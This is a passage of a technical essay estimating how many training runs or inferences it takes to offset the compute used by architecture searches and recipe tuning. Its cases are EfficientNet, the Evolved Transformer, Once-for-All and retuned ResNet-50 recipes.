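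The operation count is therefore probably close to the arithmetic the search performed, while the higher estimates are closer to how much hardware it occupied. Hernandez and Brown measure savings in operations, so the operation count is the better match for their figures.

### Break-even at AlexNet's accuracy

With each multiply-add counted as two operations, training to AlexNet's accuracy takes 5.3 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet, 2.2 × 10¹⁶ for ShuffleNet v2 and 1.2 × 10¹⁶ for EfficientNet-B0. Each EfficientNet run therefore saves 5.2 × 10¹⁷ operations compared with AlexNet but only about 10¹⁶ compared with ShuffleNet v2. Dividing the search's compute by these savings gives the break-even numbers:

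| Search estimate | Operations | Compute if one run carries the whole search, relative to AlexNet | Break-even against AlexNet | Break-even against ShuffleNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation count | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 170 times | 170 runs | 9,000 runs |
| Hardware time, one chip per device | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 700 times | 700 runs | 38,000 runs |
| Hardware time, four chips per device | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 2,800 times | 2,800 runs | 154,000 runs |

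The higher figures in the last column are probably too pessimistic. ShuffleNet v2 also relies on depthwise convolutions, so it should use hardware about as inefficiently as EfficientNet does. If it does, converting both the search and the savings to hardware time changes them by about the same factor, and the break-even number stays near 9,000.

The number of training runs needed to offset EfficientNet's search compute is uncertain because the saving per run is small. Hernandez and Brown rounded to whole epochs, and EfficientNet-B0 would break even after about 7,000 runs if it needed 3 epochs, or 14,000 if it needed 5.

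The table also sets the older networks' development compute to zero. Krizhevsky's tuning of AlexNet took at most about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ operations if he ran it only on his two GPUs. Subtracting that would lower the first break-even number from 170 to about 110.

However, the account includes only one search. Tan, Chen and colleagues report results from at least four, including one without a component called squeeze-and-excitation and one for a 22-millisecond target. There may also have been failed attempts. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020), Bender, Liu and colleagues typically needed seven searches with MnasNet's reward to get a network with the latency they wanted, because the best exponent changed with the search space. Seven full searches for EfficientNet would raise the break-even number against ShuffleNet v2 to about 65,000. There is no evidence that Tan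 and Le needed that many. They used MnasNet's exponent unchanged, and B0 came very close to its target.

### Which alternative to compare with

ShuffleNet v2 is a better baseline than AlexNet for judging what the search added. It came out in July 2018 (OpenAI's repository lists June), before EfficientNet in May 2019, so someone who wanted a small, efficient network in 2019 had no reason to train AlexNet. Comparing EfficientNet with AlexNet credits the search with everything researchers had learned since 2012, including batch normalisation and residual connections, which EfficientNet took from earlier hand-designed networks.

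EfficientNet's 44-fold gain over AlexNet shrinks when the search is included, by an amount that depends on how many training runs share the search compute. With 170 runs, the average compute per EfficientNet run equals AlexNet's and the gain disappears. With 10,000 runs, each run's share of the search is about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations, on top of its own 1.2 × 10¹⁶, and the gain is 25-fold, the same as ShuffleNet v2's. It takes about 100,000 runs to bring the gain above 40-fold.

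Nobody seems to have counted how often people have trained EfficientNets, but other researchers certainly used the code and trained models that Tan and Le released. Radosavovic and colleagues trained six sizes, B0 to B5, and report the spread between repeated runs, so their paper includes at least 12 full runs, plus many shorter ones to choose settings. A few papers like it would be enough to pass 170 runs. Passing 9,000 seems plausible for such a widely used family, but it would take many users whose runs never appeared in a paper.

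Download counts wouldn't show whether EfficientNet has saved more compute than its search used, because many users start from weights that someone else has already trained. Tan and Le also started from trained weights when they tested EfficientNet on eight other datasets. Adapting a trained model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, so each adaptation also saves less.

The more basic problem is that hardly anyone trains a network only until it matches AlexNet. A full 350-epoch run of EfficientNet-B0 takes about 10¹⁸ operations, twice as many as training AlexNet, but reaches 77% top-1 accuracy instead of about 63%. It is fairer to compare EfficientNet-B0's compute with what alternative networks need to reach a similar accuracy.

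### Savings at higher accuracy

The search looks much better at higher accuracy. EfficientNet-B1 needs 71 epochs to match ResNet-50's accuracy. If ResNet-50 needs 90 epochs, each B1 run saves about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the search breaks even after 36 runs measured by operation count, or 150 to 600 runs measured by hardware time.

EfficientNet-B4 saves even more. It is slightly more accurate than the hand-designed SENet and uses a tenth of the arithmetic per image. Even if B4 trains for 350 epochs and SENet for only 100, about 4 training runs save as much arithmetic as the search used. Measured in hardware time, it takes 18 to 70 runs.

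But the models in these comparisons were also trained with different recipes. Radosavovic and colleagues removed most of those differences by training both EfficientNets and ResNets for 100 epochs with the same plain recipe. The published EfficientNet accuracies they quote are slightly lower than those in the final version of Tan and Le's paper.

| Network | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Training time on 8 GPUs (hours) | Top-1 accuracy, plain recipe | Top-1 accuracy, as published |
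|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.4 | 11.7 | 75.1% | 76.3% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 1.0 | 18.4 | 76.6% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 4.2 | 65.1 | 78.8% | 82.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.8 | 20.4 | 78.6% | 78.0% |

With the plain recipe, EfficientNet-B2 nearly matches ResNet-50 while using a quarter of the operations. That saves about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per run, so the search breaks even after about 37 runs, almost the same as in the comparison with B1. But B2 takes 50% longer to train than ResNet-50, so someone who pays for GPUs by the hour would lose money on every run and never recover the cost of the search. B4 does even worse, taking three times as long to train as ResNet-101 for about the same accuracy.

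EfficientNet compares better on TPUs. In Tan and Le's 2021 tests on 32 TPU cores, EfficientNet-B3 took 10 hours to reach 81.5% accuracy, while a ResNet-50 with larger images and improved settings took 14.3 hours to reach 80.0%. Whether the search saves training time depends on the chip, the software and the training recipe, and retuning a ResNet can remove much of EfficientNet's remaining advantage.

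Tan and Le's later search for EfficientNetV2 dealt with this by including the time per training step in the reward. It trained up to 1,000 candidates, each about the size of EfficientNet-B4, for about 10 epochs with smaller images. At B4's ordinary training speed, that would take at most about 600 hours on 32 TPU cores, excluding compilation.

EfficientNetV2-M, one of the resulting networks, matched EfficientNet-B7's accuracy after 13 hours of training instead of 54, under the same type of training schedule. Each run saves 41 hours, so about 15 runs would save as much hardware time as the search used. Counting operations instead would capture only part of the benefit, because EfficientNetV2-M uses 37% fewer operations than B7 but takes 76% less time to train.

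### Savings when the network is used

The searches for MnasNet and EfficientNet favoured networks that need little time or arithmetic for inference, which means classifying an image once trained. They were not meant to reduce training compute, so counting only training runs leaves out the savings they were designed to produce.

EfficientNet-B0 is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 in Tan and Le's results and uses 3.7 billion fewer multiply-adds per image. The number of images needed to recover the search's compute is:

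9 × 10¹⁹ / (3.7 × 10⁹ × 2) ≈ 12 billion images

A photo service that classified a billion images a day would offset the compute used in EfficientNet's search in 12 days, after about 12 billion images, while one that classified a million a day would take 33 years. Under the higher estimates of search compute, the break-even point rises to about 50 billion and 200 billion images.

The result again depends on which network EfficientNet is compared with. At AlexNet's accuracy, EfficientNet-B0 is worse for inference than ShuffleNet v2 because it does almost three times as much arithmetic per image. This extra arithmetic would cancel its training advantage of about 10¹⁶ operations after 19 million images. Hernandez and Brown also found that the best network for inference at AlexNet's accuracy was a ShuffleNet, which was 18 times as efficient as AlexNet. At ResNet-50's accuracy, the best was EfficientNet-B0,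 which was 10 times as efficient as ResNet-50.

Reducing the number of operations doesn't reduce running time by the same factor. On one CPU core, EfficientNet-B1 used a sixteenth of ResNet-152's operations and ran 5.7 times as fast. On a V100 GPU, EfficientNet-B0 used a tenth of ResNet-50's operations but ran only about 1.6 times as fast, taking 34 milliseconds to classify 64 images compared with 53 for ResNet-50.

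MnasNet's search avoided this problem by timing every candidate on a real phone. Such a search can be worthwhile even if it never saves as much compute as it uses, since an operation on a data-centre chip matters much less than a delay that a phone's owner notices. A company might also accept a large search because it can't use a network that exceeds a fixed time limit.

### Separating search, scaling and recipe

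EfficientNet's gains come from its searched design, its scaling rule and its training recipe, and the available tests only partly separate their effects. None of these tests measures the training compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so they can't directly show how much each factor contributed to the 1.8-fold advantage over ShuffleNet v2.

Bender and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on training recipes, having trained hand-designed and searched phone networks with the same settings. MobileNet v2's accuracy rose from its published 72.0% to 73.3%, while MnasNet-B1, the version without squeeze-and-excitation, stayed at 74.5%. The searched network's lead fell from 2.5 percentage points to 1.2, so about half of the original lead came from the recipe. MnasNet-B1 was also about 9% slower in their latency estimates, which may explain some of the remaining lead.

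Radosavovic and colleagues found a similar effect for EfficientNet-B0. Longer training, stronger regularisation and other additions raised its accuracy from 74.4% to 76.3% in one set of tests. The training recipe mattered even more for larger models. Going from B0 to B4 added 6.3 points of accuracy in the published results but only 3.7 with the plain recipe. Much of the apparent benefit of scaling therefore depends on a recipe that lets large networks use their extra capacity without memorising the training images.

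Compound scaling improves accuracy on its own. When Tan and Le enlarged B0 to about 1.8 billion multiply-adds, the compound rule reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for the best way of scaling a single dimension. The rule also worked on hand-designed networks, beating the best single-dimension method by 0.6 points on MobileNet v2 and 0.7 on ResNet-50. Because the rule doesn't require an architecture search, its gains shouldn't be credited to the search.

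The search itself makes a smaller but real contribution. Bender and colleagues drew 50 random designs of similar latency from a large search space built around MobileNet v2 and kept the best. This gave 73.2% accuracy on average, about the same as MobileNet v2 itself, while their own search reached 75.3%. The gap between random sampling and search is much wider here than in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, probably because this space contains many more poor designs.

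Wu and colleagues' method shares weights between candidates, so it also used far less compute than MnasNet's. Their search took 216 GPU-hours and found a network with 74.1% accuracy and 0.295 billion multiply-adds, compared with 74.0% and 0.317 billion for MnasNet. *HourNAS* (2020) reports searching the MnasNet and EfficientNet search spaces in under 3 hours on one V100. If Wu and colleagues' search ran on V100s at 33% utilisation, it used about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. If a search of that size found a network as good as EfficientNet-B0, it would need about 400 runs to break even against ShuffleNet v2, rather than 9,000.

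Some of these later searches reused results from MnasNet's search. Cai and colleagues fixed the number of filters in each layer at nearly the values it had found. When Bender and colleagues replaced those values with a simple doubling rule and searched again, accuracy fell from 75.0% to between 73.5% and 74.0%. MnasNet's search therefore saved compute in later searches as well as in training runs, and a break-even number based only on training runs omits the savings in later searches.

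Crediting part of EfficientNet-B0's 1.8-fold advantage over ShuffleNet v2 to its recipe, however, raises the number of runs needed to recover the search's compute. If the recipe accounts for half of the advantage on a logarithmic scale, the search alone made training only about 1.3 times as efficient, and the number of runs rises from 9,000 to roughly 16,000.

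## The Evolved Transformer and Once-for-All: spreading one search over many uses

EfficientNet's search has saved compute overall only if enough people have trained the network, and nobody seems to have counted them. Researchers have argued about the same problem more openly in two other cases. One is the Evolved Transformer, a language-processing model for which two groups published estimates of the search's carbon emissions that differ by a factor of 88. The other is Once-for-All, a vision method that uses one long training run to produce networks for many devices.

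### Two estimates of one search's emissions

The Transformer is a 2017 network design, first used for translation, that most language models now build on. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) improved it with an evolutionary search that started from the original design and scored each candidate on English–German translation. After 60,000 training steps, only candidates that beat the average continued training. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates stopped there, so the search took 979 million steps instead of 3.6 billion. The resulting design matched the translation quality of the largest original Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights.

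Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that this search emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is 284 tonnes, or about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, fuel included. They took the published training speed of the big Transformer on eight P100 GPUs, which was 84 hours for 300,000 steps:

979 million steps × 84 hours / 300,000 steps ≈ 274,000 hours on eight GPUs

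They then multiplied by the machine's power draw, by 1.58 for cooling and other overheads, and by the average emissions of US electricity.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues put the figure at 3.2 tonnes in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Their team included all three designers of the Evolved Transformer, so they knew what the search had run on.

| | Strubell and colleagues assumed | The search used | Reduction |
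|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each candidate | big Transformer | base Transformer | 2.3 times |
| Text per training step | 32,768 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8 times |
| Chip | P100 | TPUv2 | 3.3 times |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times |
| Emissions per kilowatt-hour | 0.423 kg | 0.431 kg | none |

Correcting the candidate size and the amount of text per step fixes a factual error and reduces the estimate 18.7-fold. The mistake was easy to make because So and colleagues had written that they couldn't find an adequate proxy task, by which they meant that training on part of the data or stopping very early gave poor rankings. They did use smaller candidates, but the details were spread across several subsections, as Patterson and colleagues concede. Strubell and colleagues list the search in their table as 32,623 hours on a single TPU, which is almost exactly the figure in the reply.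 They gave no emissions for that entry because Google hadn't published the chip's power draw.

Strubell and colleagues set out to estimate what the search would emit on common GPUs in an average US data centre, and the corrected figure for that setup is 15.2 tonnes. Google's own run, on a different chip and in a different data centre, emitted 3.2 tonnes. A count of operations doesn't depend on either, and Patterson and colleagues put it at 2.9 × 10²¹, or about 5,500 AlexNet training runs. That is slightly more than even the higher estimate for Zoph and Le's 2016 search, so the Evolved Transformer's search was still very large.

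### Who should carry the search

Patterson and colleagues also object that the popular press treated the search as part of the cost of training one model. The press had some excuse. Strubell and colleagues' summary table lists the search under "Training one model", and their text weighs at least $150,000 of computing time against a gain of 0.1 BLEU, a score for translation quality. Both charge the whole search to one result. Some readers went further and took the five cars as typical of AI training in general, according to *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), although the lowest estimate in the original paper was 26 pounds. (Some training runs have since passed the five-car figure without any search. Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models.)

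According to the reply, researchers run a search once for each combination of problem and search space, and then reuse the design. Patterson and colleagues compare this to using a supercomputer to design a more efficient light bulb, and say it would be wrong to add the simulation's full emissions to every bulb sold.

People can reuse a design, but assigning later users a share of the compute spent finding it is an accounting choice, and that choice matters more than the factual error did. Training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer once takes 1.03 × 10¹⁹ operations, so even with every correction made, the search used about 280 times as much compute as the final run.

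The evidence for sharing one search across uses comes from Meena, a chatbot that Google trained in December 2019 using the Evolved Transformer. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the design cut emissions by 48.5 tonnes in that one run, 15 times what the search emitted. This looks optimistic, because it implies that an ordinary Transformer would have emitted 50% more than the 96.4 tonnes from Meena's training. In their own translation measurements on TPUs, the ordinary Transformer used only a third more energy (40 kilowatt-hours against 30). At that rate, the saving would be about 32 tonnes, or 10 times the search's emissions.

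The saving could also be zero. *Primer* (2021), which describes a later searched design, reports tests of the Evolved Transformer on modelling English text. On one dataset, the Evolved Transformer needed less compute than the ordinary Transformer, by a factor of 1.23, to reach the same quality. On a larger dataset, C4, it needed slightly more, with factors of 0.89 and 0.98. If Meena matched the better C4 result, the new design added about 2 tonnes of emissions. The C4 models had 110 million weights and Meena had 2.6 billion, so the result may not carry over. Meena was also so large that a saving of 3.3% of its emissions would have covered the search.

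### Once-for-All and the cost per device

A network that runs quickly on one phone may be too slow on another, so developers often want a different network for each device. Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Once-for-All*, cite the five-car figure as a reason not to design and train each one separately. They train a single large network on ImageNet and then take smaller networks out of it, weights included. They call the training procedure progressive shrinking:

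1. Train the full network for 180 epochs, with the largest filters, the most layers and the most channels.
2. Train for 125 more epochs while varying filter size. At each step the program picks a random combination of sizes, and a small filter reuses the centre of a large one.
3. Train for 150 epochs while also varying depth, by skipping the last layers of a block.
4. Train for 150 epochs while also varying width, by keeping only the most important channels in a layer.

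Image size varies throughout. In the later stages, the smaller networks are also trained to match the full network's outputs. The order matters because the large network is already well trained when training the small ones starts to change its weights. Progressive shrinking raised the top-1 accuracy of the network for a Pixel 1 phone from 72.4% to 76.0%.

The finished network contains about 2 × 10¹⁹ smaller ones, which share 7.7 million weights. To choose among them, Cai and colleagues measured the accuracy of 16,000 and trained a small accuracy predictor on the results. For each new device, they need only a table of how long each type of layer takes to run, and the search uses almost no compute.

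Training took about 1,200 GPU-hours on V100s, and collecting data for the predictor took 40. With N devices, that is 1,240 / N GPU-hours per device. An optional 75 epochs of further training for each network adds 75 GPU-hours per device and raises accuracy to 76.9%. ProxylessNAS, an earlier method by the same lead author, needs 200 GPU-hours of search and 300 of training for every device.

| Devices | Once-for-All | Once-for-All with further training | ProxylessNAS, searched for each device | MobileNet v2, trained for each device |
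|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,240 | 1,315 | 500 | 150 |
| 3 | 413 | 488 | 500 | 150 |
| 10 | 124 | 199 | 500 | 150 |
| 40 | 31 | 106 | 500 | 150 |

The figures are GPU-hours per device. Once-for-All uses fewer total GPU-hours than ProxylessNAS when there are at least three devices. It uses fewer than training the hand-designed MobileNet v2 for each device when there are at least nine, or 17 with the further training, though MobileNet v2 reaches only 72.0% accuracy.

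Cai and colleagues report a much larger saving in their headline comparison, with emissions 1,300 times lower than MnasNet's for 40 devices. This assumes a new 40,000-hour MnasNet search for every device, which is the opposite of the rule that Patterson and colleagues defend. If a developer ran one MnasNet search and used the result on all 40 devices, the ratio would fall to 32. That network would fit some of the devices badly, so this comparison isn't quite fair to Once-for-All either, but counting a new search for each device accounts for a factor of 40 on its own.

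The 1,240 GPU-hours also exclude some of the compute used in development. Cai and colleagues trained at least three of these large networks: the main one, another in ProxylessNAS's search space and a third without progressive shrinking. If each took as long as the first, the total would be about 3,700 GPU-hours, and the break-even point against ProxylessNAS would rise from three devices to eight. The main network's search space came from MobileNet v3, a partly searched design, and Cai and colleagues left the GPU-hours for that search blank in their table.

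The 1,200 hours cover training as well as search. Cai and colleagues got lower accuracy when they trained their chosen designs from scratch, so the networks benefit from both the shared weights and the choice of design.

### Counting experiments instead of uses

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, proposed a measure that ignores later users altogether:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

The computation needed to produce a published result is proportional to the computation per example, multiplied by the number of training examples and the number of tuning experiments. If all three double, the total rises eightfold. Schwartz and colleagues want papers to report the total number of operations behind a result, including every tuning run. They prefer operations to carbon emissions as a measure because emissions depend on the local electricity supply.

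They describe the formula as a simplification, since it omits the number of epochs and treats all experiments as using the same amount of compute. This makes a big difference for a search that stops most candidates early. Counting a full 300,000 steps for each of the 15,000 Evolved Transformer candidates gives 4.5 billion steps, 4.6 times the real number.

Strubell and colleagues give an unusually complete record of ordinary tuning, where the same problem appears. To develop LISA, a hand-designed model that analyses sentence structure, they ran 4,789 jobs over 172 days and used 239,942 GPU-hours. Training the model once takes 120 GPU-hours, so the accurate multiplier is about 2,000 full-length runs. Setting H to 4,789 would overstate the total 2.4-fold, because many jobs were short. Relative to the final training run, LISA's development still used far more compute than the Evolved Transformer,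 one of the largest architecture searches, which has a multiplier of 280.

The formula uses only terms that researchers know when they publish, and it counts each experiment once, in the paper that reports it. But it makes the inventors of a reusable design look wasteful and everyone who copies it look efficient. Schwartz and colleagues praise the release of trained models because it saves others from retraining them, yet their formula doesn't account for that saving. *HyperMixer* (2022), on an alternative to the Transformer that needs fewer resources, applies the idea but considers E, D and H separately, on the grounds that a single total is often ambiguous. For H, it uses the expected performance after a given number of random tuning trials, which lets readers compare methods at equal tuning effort.

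### When nobody knows the number of uses

Amortised cost has the opposite weakness, because n is known only afterwards. Google released the Evolved Transformer's code and search space publicly (Google Research, *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures*), so there is no list of users. Patterson and colleagues cite more than 4,000 copies of the public code for EfficientNet and a related object detector as evidence of reuse, but someone who copies the code may train the network many times or never. One run per copy would still be less than half of the roughly 9,000 runs needed to break even against ShuffleNet v2.

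Uses also differ enormously in size. Each training run of the medium Evolved Transformer saves about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations compared with the big Transformer, so 500 such runs save as much compute as the search used. Meena's training used 1.12 × 10²³ operations, equal to 11,000 of those runs. If the search had served only Meena and one of these translation models, an equal split would assign the translation model 140 times its own training compute. Dividing the search in proportion to each run's compute would add 2.6% to each model's total. That seems more sensible, but it requires knowing the number of runs and the size of each.

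The useful life of a design is just as hard to predict. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), the Evolved Transformer was about 1.3 times as fast as the original Transformer, and Primer, which appeared two years later, was 4.2 times as fast. Choosing the Evolved Transformer after that probably wasted compute. Not every earlier use counts as a saving either, because a run that wouldn't otherwise have happened saves no compute. Patterson and colleagues note that more efficient training may lead more people to train models.

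Calculating a break-even number doesn't require forecasting n, but it still requires knowing the saving per run. For the Evolved Transformer, that saving depended on the task.

### Searches that nobody uses

If a search finds nothing useful, n is zero, so there is no run to assign its compute to and it is left out of the estimates. Suppose a laboratory runs ten searches of 100 units each, and only one produces a design, which people then train 1,000 times. Counting only that search adds 0.1 units to each run, while counting all ten adds 1 unit. In general, if a fraction p of searches succeed, each run's share of the search compute, including failed searches, is S / (p × n).

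Before the main search, So and colleagues tested six ways of running it, three times each, with up to 446 million steps per run. That makes up to 8 billion steps, eight times as many as the main search, and neither carbon estimate includes them. At the same emissions per step, they would add up to about 26 tonnes to the 3.2. At that upper limit, Meena's claimed saving would be 1.6 times the total instead of 15 times, and the lower estimate of the saving, 32 tonnes, would barely exceed the total. The trials showed which search method worked, but none of them produced the Evolved Transformer.

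A laboratory could add up the compute used in its own failed attempts if it kept records, and Patterson and colleagues say Google was building a tool to log energy use across the whole training process. Outsiders can't do this, because papers rarely report the total compute used in development, and nobody can check the figures when they do.

Pooling also requires deciding which searches to count together. Zoph and Le's 2016 search led to NASNet, whose search space So and colleagues adapted for the Evolved Transformer, but it looks like a failure when counted alone because its own network saved so little compute. Depending on which searches are pooled, either none or most of the 2016 search's compute is attributed to the users of those later designs.

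## ResNet-50 retrained with better-tuned recipes

ResNet-50, a hand-designed network from 2015, reaches 76.1% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet with PyTorch's default settings. By 2021, researchers had raised the accuracy of essentially the same network to 80.4% by improving its training recipe, which includes the length of training, image augmentation, and settings such as the learning rate. The trial runs used to find such a recipe are even easier to leave out of an efficiency estimate than an architecture search is.

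### Three recipes for one network

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept ResNet-50's architecture unchanged and looked for the best way to train it. They published three recipes for different training budgets. The operation counts below are based on 4.1 billion multiply-adds per full-size image, and fewer for the A3 recipe in proportion to its smaller image area.

| Recipe | Epochs | Training image width | Hours on four V100s | Operations | Top-1 accuracy |
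|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 90 | 224 pixels | – | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 76.1% |
| A3 | 100 | 160 pixels | 15 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 224 pixels | 55 | 9.4 × 10¹⁸ | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 224 pixels | 110 | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 80.4% |

All three recipes alter the training images heavily. They use Mixup, which blends two photographs, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another. Their loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, so a blend of a dog and a cat counts fully as both.

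A1 gains 4.3 points over the default recipe, but it also uses almost seven times as many operations, so not all of the gain is due to tuning. A3 is better evidence of tuning's effect because it adds 2 points with 43% fewer operations than the default, although about 0.3 of those points come from a looser crop of the test images.

A3's effect on efficiency is easier to judge against a larger network. ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, reaches 77.4% with PyTorch's settings. Training it for 90 epochs, at 7.9 billion multiply-adds per image, takes 5.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. ResNet-50 with A3 exceeds that accuracy using 1.6 × 10¹⁸, so the recipe alone made training at least 3.4 times as efficient at this accuracy. This is within the range of 2- to 4-fold gains that Hernandez and Brown got from a new learning-rate schedule at AlexNet's accuracy.

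### How much compute the tuning used

Wightman and colleagues say they tried numerous variations, but they don't give a total. Their results tables do allow a minimum. They list 37 different settings, 29 of them for A2 and four each for A1 and A3:

29 × 9.4 × 10¹⁸ + 4 × 1.9 × 10¹⁹ + 4 × 1.6 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about four times the operation count for EfficientNet's architecture search, and it excludes the earlier exploration that narrowed the ranges. If all of the counted compute is attributed to A3, training with A3 instead of the default recipe would save as much after about 290 runs, which isn't many for a network as widely used as ResNet-50.

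They also trained A2 with 100 different random seeds to measure noise, not to tune the recipe, which took another 9.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Most of the 37 settings tried in tuning ran only once, so luck could affect which one looked best. If 29 settings were equally good, the best of them would look about 0.2 points better than average by chance. Some of the smaller choices in the recipes may therefore be no better than the alternatives, despite the compute used to make them.

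### Step-by-step changes to a larger ResNet

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) starts with a 200-layer ResNet and adds changes one at a time. The first eight affect only training, and the last two slightly alter the architecture.

| Change, added in this order | Top-1 accuracy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 90 epochs | 79.0% | – |
| Smooth learning-rate decline | 79.3% | +0.3 |
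| 350 epochs | 78.8% | −0.5 |
| Averaging the weights over time | 79.1% | +0.3 |
| Label smoothing (less certain targets) | 80.4% | +1.3 |
| Stochastic depth (skipping random layers) | 80.6% | +0.2 |
| RandAugment (random image alterations) | 81.0% | +0.4 |
| Dropout (switching off random signals) | 80.7% | −0.3 |
| Lower weight decay (a pull on weights towards zero) | 82.2% | +1.5 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation (rescaling channels) | 82.9% | +0.7 |
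| ResNet-D (gentler shrinking of the image) | 83.4% | +0.5 |

Training changes account for 3.2 of the 4.4 points, or about three quarters. But one of those changes, going from 90 to 350 epochs, multiplied the final run's compute by 3.9. The table doesn't show how much accuracy the other changes would have added at 90 epochs, so the full 3.2 points can't be counted as an efficiency gain.

The changes also depend on each other. Training for more epochs lowered accuracy at first, because the network memorised its training images, and helped only once other changes prevented that. In a separate test, reducing the weight decay of a plain ResNet-50 lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, but the same change raised it by 0.5 points when combined with RandAugment, label smoothing and dropout. Someone who tested each change alone and kept only those that raised accuracy would have rejected some of the most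 valuable ones. Testing all combinations of the eight training changes would take 256 runs.

After settling the recipe, Bello and colleagues studied how to enlarge the network. They list five widths, seven depths and five image sizes, or 175 combinations, with the full 350 epochs of training for each, but don't say whether they ran them all. If they did, and if operations grow in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and image size, the study would have used about 1.9 × 10²² operations, which is 200 times as many as EfficientNet's search and several times as many as the largest architecture search covered so far. Even a tenth of the combinations, chosen evenly across the grid, would have used 20 times as many operations as EfficientNet's search.

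The resulting family, ResNet-RS, is hand-designed, so an estimate that excludes searched networks to avoid hidden compute, as Epoch AI's regression might seem to do, would still include it. Whether a network was searched or hand-designed is therefore a poor indicator of how much experiment compute it needed.

Bello and colleagues trained at full length because short trials would have given the wrong scaling rule. Making a ResNet wider was the best way to enlarge it in 10-epoch runs, but making it deeper was best in 350-epoch runs. For a new task, they recommend training a small subset of model sizes in full, and argue that skipping the architecture search offsets the extra compute. That seems reasonable for a handful of runs, but their own study was probably far larger.

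### Speed compared with EfficientNet

ResNet-RS matches EfficientNet's accuracy while training 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on TPUs and 2.1 to 3.3 times as fast on GPUs. At the top of the TPU range, ResNet-RS-350 and EfficientNet-B6 both reach 84.0% accuracy. ResNet-RS-350 does 1.8 times as much arithmetic per image, but a training step on eight TPUv3 cores takes 1.1 seconds instead of 3.0, so 350 epochs take 5.6 days instead of 15.2.

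EfficientNet-B6 is therefore more efficient by operation count but much less efficient by training time, again because of its depthwise convolutions. These probably also slowed the search that produced EfficientNet.

The comparison slightly favors ResNet-RS. B6 was trained with an older augmentation method, and Bello and colleagues estimate that a newer one would add 0.1 to 0.3 points. They also found that EfficientNets improve when image size grows more slowly than Tan and Le's compound rule prescribes. ResNet-RS still outperformed these rescaled EfficientNets, but by less.

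### How a recipe gets credited to an architecture

Wightman and colleagues write accuracy as a function f(A, T, N) of the architecture A, the training recipe T and measurement noise N. Leaving out the noise, a typical paper compares a new architecture on a new recipe with an old architecture on an old one. The difference splits into two parts:

f(A_new, T_new) − f(A_old, T_old) = [f(A_new, T_new) − f(A_old, T_new)] + [f(A_old, T_new) − f(A_old, T_old)]

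The first bracket is the architecture's effect and the second is the recipe's. A paper that never retrains the old network can't separate them, and readers tend to credit the whole difference to the architecture, which is usually what the paper is about.

EfficientNet shows how large the error can be. Tan and Le point out that EfficientNet-B4 improves on ResNet-50 by 6.7 points with a similar number of operations per image. But their ResNet-50 figure came from the original paper, while B4 had EfficientNet's customised recipe, including stochastic depth and dropout. Later tests make it possible to compare the two networks in other ways:

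| Recipe | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe for ResNet-50, new one for B4 | 76.3% | 83.0% | 6.7 |
| Radosavovic and colleagues' plain recipe for both | 76.8% | 78.8% | 2.0 |
| A2 for both | 79.8% | 82.4% | 2.6 |
| A1 for both | 80.4% | 81.6% | 1.2 |
| Best of these for each | 80.4% | 83.0% | 2.6 |

The architecture, including B4's larger images, accounts for 1.2 to 2.6 points of the difference, and the recipe accounts for the remaining 4 to 5.5.

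Using one recipe for both networks doesn't fully solve the problem, because the recipe may suit one of them better. Wightman and colleagues tuned a separate 300-epoch recipe, T2, for DeiT-S, an image transformer with about as many weights as ResNet-50. ResNet-50 was more accurate with A2 (79.9% to 79.6%), but DeiT-S was more accurate with T2 (80.4% to 79.2%). On a second set of test images, DeiT-S was ahead with both recipes, though only by 0.2 points with A2.

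Squeeze-and-excitation raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 76.7% in older results, but under the A1 recipe the network was 0.4 points less accurate with it than without it. It did help in the 200-layer network, which was trained with a different recipe.

The best of the three recipes beat the earlier published accuracy for 17 of the 24 networks that had one. The exceptions were mostly larger networks or ones with carefully tuned recipes of their own. A version of EfficientNetV2-M fell from 84.8% to 80.6% with A1, the longest recipe, and did better with the shortest. Wightman and colleagues conclude that no recipe is universal and that researchers should optimise the architecture and the training together. Doing that for every comparison would take a lot more tuning compute.

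### EfficientNet's savings against a retuned ResNet-50

Training ResNet-50 with a better recipe also reduces EfficientNet's compute savings over it. A 350-epoch run of EfficientNet-B0 takes about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations and reaches 77.1% accuracy, while B1 takes 1.9 × 10¹⁸ and reaches 79.1%. ResNet-50 trained with the A3 recipe falls between them on both measures, with 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations and 78.1%.

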